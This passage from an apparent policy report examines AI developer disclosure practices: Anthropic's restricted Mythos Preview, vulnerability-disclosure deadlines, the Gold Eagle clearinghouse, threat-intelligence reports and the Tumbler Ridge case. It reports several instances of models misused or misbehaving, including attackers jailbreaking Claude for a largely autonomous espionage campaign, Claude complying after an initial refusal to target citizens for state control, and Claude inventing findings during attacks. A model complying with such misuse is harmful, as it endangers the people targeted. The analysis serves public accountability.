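Anthropic published its test results in a *system card*, a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model that customers could not buy. Anthropic's separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the danger that the model itself might act in ways the company did not intend.

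The public therefore learned a great deal about an ability that very few people could use. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that defenders get time to prepare only if attackers do not know about an ability or cannot get access to a model that has it. By announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up secrecy and relied on restricting access.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 11 launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports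 open-source software.

About 50 organisations had access at first. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 more and that the original partners had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. By October, the partners' total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

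One objection is that the programme favoured large firms. Starting with them made sense because a single fix from Apple or Microsoft protects a huge number of people. But a small company that makes software for hospital pharmacies had to wait, even though it may be just as exposed and have far fewer staff to respond. JPMorganChase was also the only bank among the launch partners, although every bank faces the same attackers.

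Confidentiality made this worse, because partners could not freely share what they learned. Tech Brew quotes Anthropic as saying that partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements, and that it later loosened them so that important information could spread. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

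In October Anthropic widened access by replacing Glasswing with a programme that has three levels. Open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised break-in tests. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet that group, and existing Glasswing members are moving into it, so the early partners keep their advantage.

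### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could not try Mythos Preview, and some suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That similarity does not show that the warning was false, and AISI, which tested Mythos Preview independently, called it a step up from earlier models. The Decoder reports that AISI had already cut its estimate of how long models' hacking abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

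Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping its best model off the general market, which makes it less likely that the warning was only advertising. The figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities is harder to verify because it comes from a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot check that.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to examine. The company keeps a public ledger with a *hash* for each vulnerability it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes the details of a vulnerability, anyone can compute their hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

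The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic found a vulnerability. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders would need their own saved copies of the ledger to prove that an entry existed on a given day. The ledger also can't reveal vulnerabilities that Anthropic left out.

Outsiders have nevertheless used the list to check whether Anthropic keeps its commitment. In June the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had missed its 90-day deadline for publishing ten entries, and that another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days.

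### OpenAI's approach

When OpenAI has found dangerous abilities in its models, it has mostly released the models with added safeguards. Its framework rates an ability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with that ability. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking. OpenAI put both models on sale, and security professionals could apply for fuller access to the hacking abilities.

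This approach gives ordinary users and small defenders access sooner. It also relies heavily on the safeguards, which outsiders often get past. Because GPT-5.5 was publicly available and about equal to Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, Glasswing's partners may have had a head start of a couple of months at most.

The government has since intervened with both companies. It imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported in July that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

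### Flaws in other people's software

A developer whose model finds a hole in someone else's program is in the same position as the researcher who finds a hole in an office router, so the usual practice of coordinated disclosure applies. The main policies differ most on how long the developer waits before publishing:

| Policy | Deadline for a fix | Publication of full details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Usually once the software's maker consents |
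| Google's Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after a fix that met the deadline, otherwise at the deadline |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | At the deadline, whether or not there is a fix |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Usually 45 days after a patch |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Usually 30 days after a patch |

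OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends leaving the timing of disclosure open. The company expected its models to find more bugs and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to fix properly. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets the company publish without consent in several situations, such as when attackers are already using the vulnerability or the software's maker doesn't respond. But the company decides when those conditions apply, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy. A maker could delay publication for a long time by responding without fixing the vulnerability.

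Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software, uses deadlines to prevent this. To add pressure, Willis (2025) announced a trial in July 2025 in which the team would name the product and its maker and publish the deadline about a week after reporting a vulnerability, but give no technical details. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding bugs, joined the trial. Customers can then ask the maker about the repair, though attackers also get a hint about where to look. Anthropic's ledger hides the name of the affected software until the disclosure period ends, which gives attackers less help but means customers don't know to ask about a repair.

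Anthropic and Project Zero both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic's argument that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Project Zero gave the same reason and added that attackers can now work out how to exploit a vulnerability by studying the patch. Long embargoes made more sense when bugs stayed secret for years, as most of the zero-days in the older collection described earlier did. If attackers with AI models will find the same bug within weeks, a 90-day embargo mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

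Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension to its new deadline for a maker that is making progress, and shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the bug. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also promises to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it a large number of reports.

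Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy will not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. As models find more bugs than people can review, a growing share could end up without a disclosure deadline.

### More bugs than people can fix

Anthropic's count of its findings in open-source software shows where the work piles up. On November 2, 2026, the figures were:

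| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first shortage is of reviewers, since outside firms had examined only about a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, so the model's findings are usually correct, though the rate might be lower for the rest because Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, and says it lacks the capacity to report them all.

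Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them. That share should rise because some reports were recent, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers with little time or money for security.

The problem seems to extend well beyond Anthropic's scans. ITPro cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. *Policy Pulse* reported in May that the US government's National Vulnerability Database had marked 29,000 records in its backlog as "Not Scheduled" for analysis.

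Critics think shorter deadlines will make matters worse. ITPro quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who responded to Project Zero's new policy by warning that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Publishing an unpatched vulnerability because a volunteer missed a deadline helps attackers immediately, while users may be able to do little except stop using the software. Anthropic seems to recognise this. When it announced its 30-day deadline, it also gave maintainers 30 extra days for serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day one.

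OpenAI's flexibility is easier on overworked volunteers, but without deadlines a developer can accumulate many secret, unpatched vulnerabilities, which would be very valuable to a thief. A reasonable compromise is to keep the deadline, extend it for maintainers who are making progress, and help them with the repairs. Anthropic already includes a suggested patch with its report when it has one. A developer with the money to find thousands of bugs in volunteers' software can also pay for some of the repairs.

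### The 2024 proposal for a coordinator

In a 2024 paper, O'Brien and colleagues proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software flaws to dangerous abilities. *Finders*, such as developers, government testers and independent researchers, would report an ability to a *coordinator*, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to *defenders* who could act on it, such as a cybersecurity agency, other AI developers or companies that make DNA to order. The public would find out later, to give defenders as much time as possible.

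One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios closely anticipates Mythos Preview. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result, and federal agencies and the company then use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

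In reality, Anthropic chose the first defenders itself and announced the ability on the day it launched the programme. The scenario's year of preparation also looks optimistic, because GPT-5.5 soon had comparable results and few of the reported bugs have patches.

The paper recommends that Congress create the coordinator, strengthen reporting requirements, and name a lead agency for each kind of danger so that someone is responsible for acting on a report. It also warns that if definitions are vague, companies afraid of penalties might flood the coordinator with trivial reports.

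### Gold Eagle and the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that adopted parts of this idea. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals separately with software vulnerabilities and with the models that find them.

It ordered the Treasury and other agencies to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle receives reports, checks that the vulnerabilities are real and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then become cases in VINCE, the platform that CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with software makers. Removing duplicates spares maintainers from reading repeated reports of the same bug when several companies are scanning the same programs.

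The order created a voluntary arrangement for models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If so, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which partly answers the objection that Glasswing favoured large firms.

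| | O'Brien and colleagues' proposal | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking, biological and other weapons, loss of control over AI | Hacking |
| What the clearinghouse receives | Evidence of dangerous abilities | Vulnerabilities in software |
| Who reports an ability | Developers, government testers, outside researchers | Developers |
| Obligation | Stronger legal requirements, plus voluntary reports | Voluntary |

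Gold Eagle cannot make a company fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained at the launch which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It does little about the shortage of maintainers' time, which is the larger problem in Anthropic's figures.

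Companies may also hesitate to contribute. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that the main legal protections for sharing such information with the government were authorised only until September 30, 2026.

The order does not cover biology. O'Brien and colleagues' other scenario involves an open-source biological design tool that becomes much better at designing pathogens. Governments would need early notice because vaccines and screening systems take far longer to develop than a software patch, and nobody can withdraw an open-source tool. The order assigns no agency to receive such a report.

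## Reports on customers who misuse a model

A developer can withhold a dangerous new model from most people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it has much less control over how customers use the models it already sells. When a developer catches a customer using a model to steal data or spy on dissidents, the public usually finds out from a threat intelligence report, often months later, though people in immediate danger need to know much sooner.

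### From a blocked request to a published case

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, examine it, work out who is behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned. The first sign of misuse may come from an automated system, a staff member, a partner's tip or public information. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar mix of classifiers, other automated tools, user reports and human review.

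One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) went through all six steps. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how easily it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

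The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and told the affected companies and government authorities.

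The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform further from new accounts with new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, and it helped edit the results of the chikungunya research. Anthropic says it is still banning connected accounts as it finds them and using what it learned to improve its safeguards.

The public learned of this four months after the first ban. Anthropic named the virus but withheld the country, the institutions and the research techniques. It did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and it feared that identifying them could endanger them. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said Anthropic did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance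 and weapons*. Withholding the names was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the military connection, which was much of the reason for concern.

### What the reports contain

In a typical case study, the company gives the attacker a code name, says who it thinks is responsible and how confident it is, and describes the targets and how the attacker used the model. The study ends with the company's response. Many studies also list *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses and domain names. Other organisations can search their own records for these to see whether the same attacker has reached them.

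The reports usually leave out the victims' names, the attacker's full prompts and the details of how the company detects misuse. Publishing these could hurt victims or help attackers. Anthropic's September report also omits the total number of accounts the company banned and any estimate of how many legitimate customers it banned by mistake. Those omissions are harder to defend, since neither number would help a criminal much.

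Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, included a company that ran political influence campaigns for paying clients. The later ones changed a good deal in scope and in the evidence they offered:

| Report | Subject | Evidence offered | Problems admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Several kinds of crime, including extortion of at least 17 organisations | Simulated versions of the attacker's files; indicators from the extortion case shared with partners | Claude had helped during live break-ins |
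| November 2025 | One espionage campaign against about 30 targets | A narrative and diagrams, with no public indicators | Attackers had jailbroken Claude |
| September 2026 | Seven kinds of harm | Public indicators for many cases | Uneven safeguards, returning offenders and a surveillance system still in use |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described an extortionist who used the company's coding tool to break into networks, sort the stolen data and write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier to detect that kind of activity. The report also described North Koreans who relied on Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government despite sanctions.

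The admissions in the September 2026 report are more specific than those in the earlier ones. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese security organs, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on the customer's computers with local AI models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the surveillance.

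Admissions like these make the report more believable, because a company writing pure advertising would have left them out, though Anthropic still chose which failures to include.

### Corroboration from other companies

Reports from several companies are most useful when they describe the same attacker from different positions. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking spy using Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets, partly by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests would download malicious software. Microsoft had described the same method of theft and delivery in July 2026. Readers can compare the account of the company whose model the spy used with that of a company whose software many of the victims run.

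OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic then found an account producing batches of 50 posts meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, also prompted an inquiry into a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved.

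The companies also support one another's complaints about rivals copying their models through distillation. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of this in September, OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025, and Google published its own tracker of it in 2026. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US security agencies made a similar accusation in the same week as Anthropic's report. Beijing rejected the accusation. All three companies lose business to copied models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated observers would be.

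Anthropic disclosed in a planned report that its safeguards were uneven, whereas OpenAI's most serious admission of 2026, about a customer who later killed eight people, followed a newspaper investigation and a summons from the Canadian government. But Anthropic's schedule is not a good example to follow, because ten months passed between its November 2025 and September 2026 reports. It published a disclosure about distillation and a statistical study in between.

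### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most criticised report was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the roughly 30 attempted break-ins had succeeded.

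Anthropic published the case in November and called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The company reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

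Anthropic at first wrote in the web summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. He said it contained no indicators of compromise and that the attackers had used ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Both comments appear in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

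Klein's answer is adequate for the companies inside those agreements, but it does not help a small chemical manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic and wants to know whether the group has been in its network. Secrecy can protect an ongoing investigation, because attackers who see their addresses on a public list will switch to new ones. By November, though, this group had been locked out of its accounts for weeks and presumably knew that Anthropic had noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic published addresses and domain names for many cases, which suggests that it could have published at least some of the earlier evidence more widely.

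Indicators would not have settled the whole argument, because Anthropic made several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- **The attacks happened.** Indicators would let possible victims look for matching traces, and a victim could confirm a break-in publicly or to a trusted investigator.
- **Claude did most of the work.** Outsiders would need session records, including the failures. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had made things up and how often people had intervened.
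- **The Chinese state was behind it.** Other security companies would need to compare the group's equipment and methods with those of known groups. Klein pointed to such overlaps, to the choice of targets, and to working hours of nine to six with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said there was further evidence that he could not reveal.

The figure of 80 to 90% covers only the tactical operations, not the earlier work of building the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that building this software was the hardest part and that humans had done it. He estimated that the same attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which is a more useful measure of what the attackers gained.

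A developer could answer most of these doubts without publishing dangerous material, by letting an outside body such as AISI read the session records and publish its own judgement. Readers would then have to trust that body instead of the company whose product and reputation were at stake.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies describe the most striking attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

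They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques mentioned in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad attack stages. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm.

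The score is the sum of these parts, so a zero on one part does not make the total zero, as it would on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. Someone who builds working malware still gets a meaningful score even if there is no sign of a victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65% to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for *lateral movement*, spreading from one computer to others inside a network. They had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an attacker used was a much weaker indicator of risk. The espionage group from 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

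In the most quoted result, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting attackers operating inside a victim's network, the share would go up even if attackers had not changed.

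The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to match to the catalogue. A user whom the company banned after two suspicious requests would probably not be included. The sample therefore leans towards busy attackers, and the median of 16 techniques per account is likely to be higher than it would be for all misusers.

The study also seems to treat each account as one attacker. Anthropic's September report describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. If hackers also use many accounts each, a few persistent people could greatly affect the percentages.

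### Estimating what goes unseen

These reports don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that the September cases "aren't typical misuse", and a percentage of banned accounts can't be read as a share of all customers or cyberattacks. The company can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other models or how they carry out their plans. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may never appear in any developer's report.

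According to the September report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the company chose the period and the group in advance, this count is better evidence of how often such activity occurs than a selection of alarming cases. It covers only users whom Anthropic could link to those institutions.

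Developers could also estimate how many malicious accounts they miss. Suppose a classifier finds 100 malicious accounts in a month, and outside tips independently lead to 20, ten of which the classifier also found. If the classifier catches the same share of all malicious accounts, which is half, there are about 200. The classifier and the tips together found 110, so about 90 went unnoticed. Biologists use this technique to estimate fish populations. The estimate would be too low if the classifier and the tips tended to find the same careless users, but a rough estimate with that warning would be better than none.

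### Warning the victims

A *duty to warn* is an obligation to tell a person in danger, or someone who can protect them, in time for them to act. The warning must also be specific to be of much use. A public report has a different purpose, which is to help people learn how criminals work, and it can do that even if it appears months later and leaves out every name.

Large organisations are the easiest victims to warn. In the September report, Anthropic describes break-ins by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to release it unless paid. They took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, and at an airline they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic says it contacted victims as well as the authorities, but it doesn't say how many victims it reached or how quickly. It could not realistically write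 to every passenger, but the airline can, so the developer's duty is mainly to make sure the airline knows.

A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which users paid to exchange messages, unaware that many of their matches were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters powered by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Some users told the characters about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and gave Apple and Google details about the apps.

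The report doesn't mention any direct warning to the customers. Anthropic may not have had their contact details, but the app stores could probably have reached many of them. Anthropic did publish the names of several of the apps, but a former customer could recognise one only by reading a long security report, five months after the conversations. A direct message would have been much better for people who were losing money to a false relationship.

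A warning can also put its recipient in danger. The ten Chinese citizens whom the authorities wanted to control might have benefited from a warning, but a message from an American company could have attracted police attention. In such a case, a developer would do better to consult a human rights organisation with experience of the country before contacting anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

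Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into that decision. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's rule was to do so only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting, because it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

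OpenAI said it was cautious because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting customers raises privacy issues, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Both concerns are real, but they have to be weighed against what the police could have added. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. They had also once removed guns, which were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. That history and the violent messages OpenAI had would have looked more serious together than either did alone. Nobody can know whether a call to police in June would have prevented the killings in February.

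Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa and came away disappointed. Two days later O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. The letter contained several admissions and promises:

- OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible "several months ago", on expert advice, according to Global News. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user may not discuss the target, as Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* adds.
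- Under its new protocols, the company would report the same account if it discovered it now, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.
- Van Rootselaar had got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company promised better detection of returning users and a direct contact for Canadian police.

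If OpenAI relaxed its criteria months before the letter, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already flagged, including this one, but it evidently did not do so in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this.

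The second account also shows why a ban alone is a weak response. A ban stops one account from getting help, but it doesn't change the person's intentions, and the company may lose its best source of information about them. The operator of the chikungunya platform also returned within days. A developer worried enough to ban someone over violence should at least look hard for that person's next account.

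Later allegations concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were her conversations with the chatbot. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist who wrote the article said he was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a further allegation that the chatbot had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's model gave dangerous help as well as receiving warning signs, and the company owes the families an explanation of that too.

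### Privacy and false alarms

One problem with reporting more people to the police is that attackers are so rare that even an accurate detection system would mostly flag people who aren't planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and an automated system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. If the company sent every name to the police, officers would spend nearly all their time on novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress.

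If human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 81 of the 90 real cases, the police receive about 180 names, nearly half of them real. The Tumbler Ridge account had already reached human review, since a dozen employees had discussed it. The risk of overwhelming the police is a good argument against automatic reporting, but a much weaker one against reporting the few cases that trained staff find alarming.

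Privacy is a more lasting objection. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told The Straits Times that it would be a mistake to let AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision a missed opportunity but accepted that users may worry about being spied on. People with violent thoughts who fear a visit from the police may stop talking to a chatbot that would have encouraged them to get help.

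OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the test for notifying police as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company now uses structured criteria to assess risk, with mental health and behavioural experts advising on difficult cases, so outsiders cannot tell from the published wording how much the practice has changed. A separate policy covers government requests for user data, which helps only when the police already know whom to ask about. Under that policy, OpenAI discloses data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

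Requiring a risk to be imminent before reporting it to the police seems too strict, because a company sees little of a person's life beyond his or her messages. A better policy would be to report any case in which trained reviewers find a credible risk of serious violence, and to report the most urgent cases at once. For the others, the company could first ask an outside specialist, and then pass on only the messages that show the danger. It could also publish how many people it reports each year and how many of those reports the police considered useful, which would show whether the threshold was too high or too low.

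The right threshold also depends on which police force receives the report. Anthropic's September report describes security services in China and Iran that treat critics as threats to public order. A company that automatically passed violent-sounding messages to the local police in every country would eventually report a dissident to the security services pursuing them. OpenAI told BetaKit that it was working on how its systems account for "country and community context". For some countries, that should mean sending no reports to the local police.

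## Public postmortems after a failure

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shootings comes from a newspaper investigation. A company can also investigate its own failure and publish a postmortem that explains what went wrong and what will change.

Companies publish other documents after a failure that readers can mistake for a postmortem. If a company's AI agent deleted its payroll records, a *first notice* would tell staff within hours, before anyone knew the cause, that their pay would be late and how to get an emergency advance. An *apology* would acknowledge that the staff deserved better. A *legal statement* would protect the company in case the staff sued, so its lawyers would keep admissions out of it. Only a postmortem would explain why the agent had permission to delete the records and why nobody had made a backup.

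Readers can judge a postmortem by how well it answers six questions:

1. What happened, in what order, and when did the company learn of it?
2. Which warnings did the company miss?
3. What were the underlying causes?
4. Which decisions by its leaders contributed?
5. Whom else did the failure affect, and how?
6. What will change, and by when?

### Asking what allowed the error

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat next to each other. He recommended giving them different shapes, whereas punishing the pilots would have left the next crew with the same confusing controls.

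Under international civil aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

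Software engineers borrowed the idea and called it the *blameless postmortem*. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy popularised it in 2012, and Google's engineers described their version in a 2016 book. Engineers writing one assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If a mistyped command takes down a website, they ask why a single command could do that and why nothing caught the mistake. Engineers who expect punishment tend to hide such details, so the company learns less from the failure.

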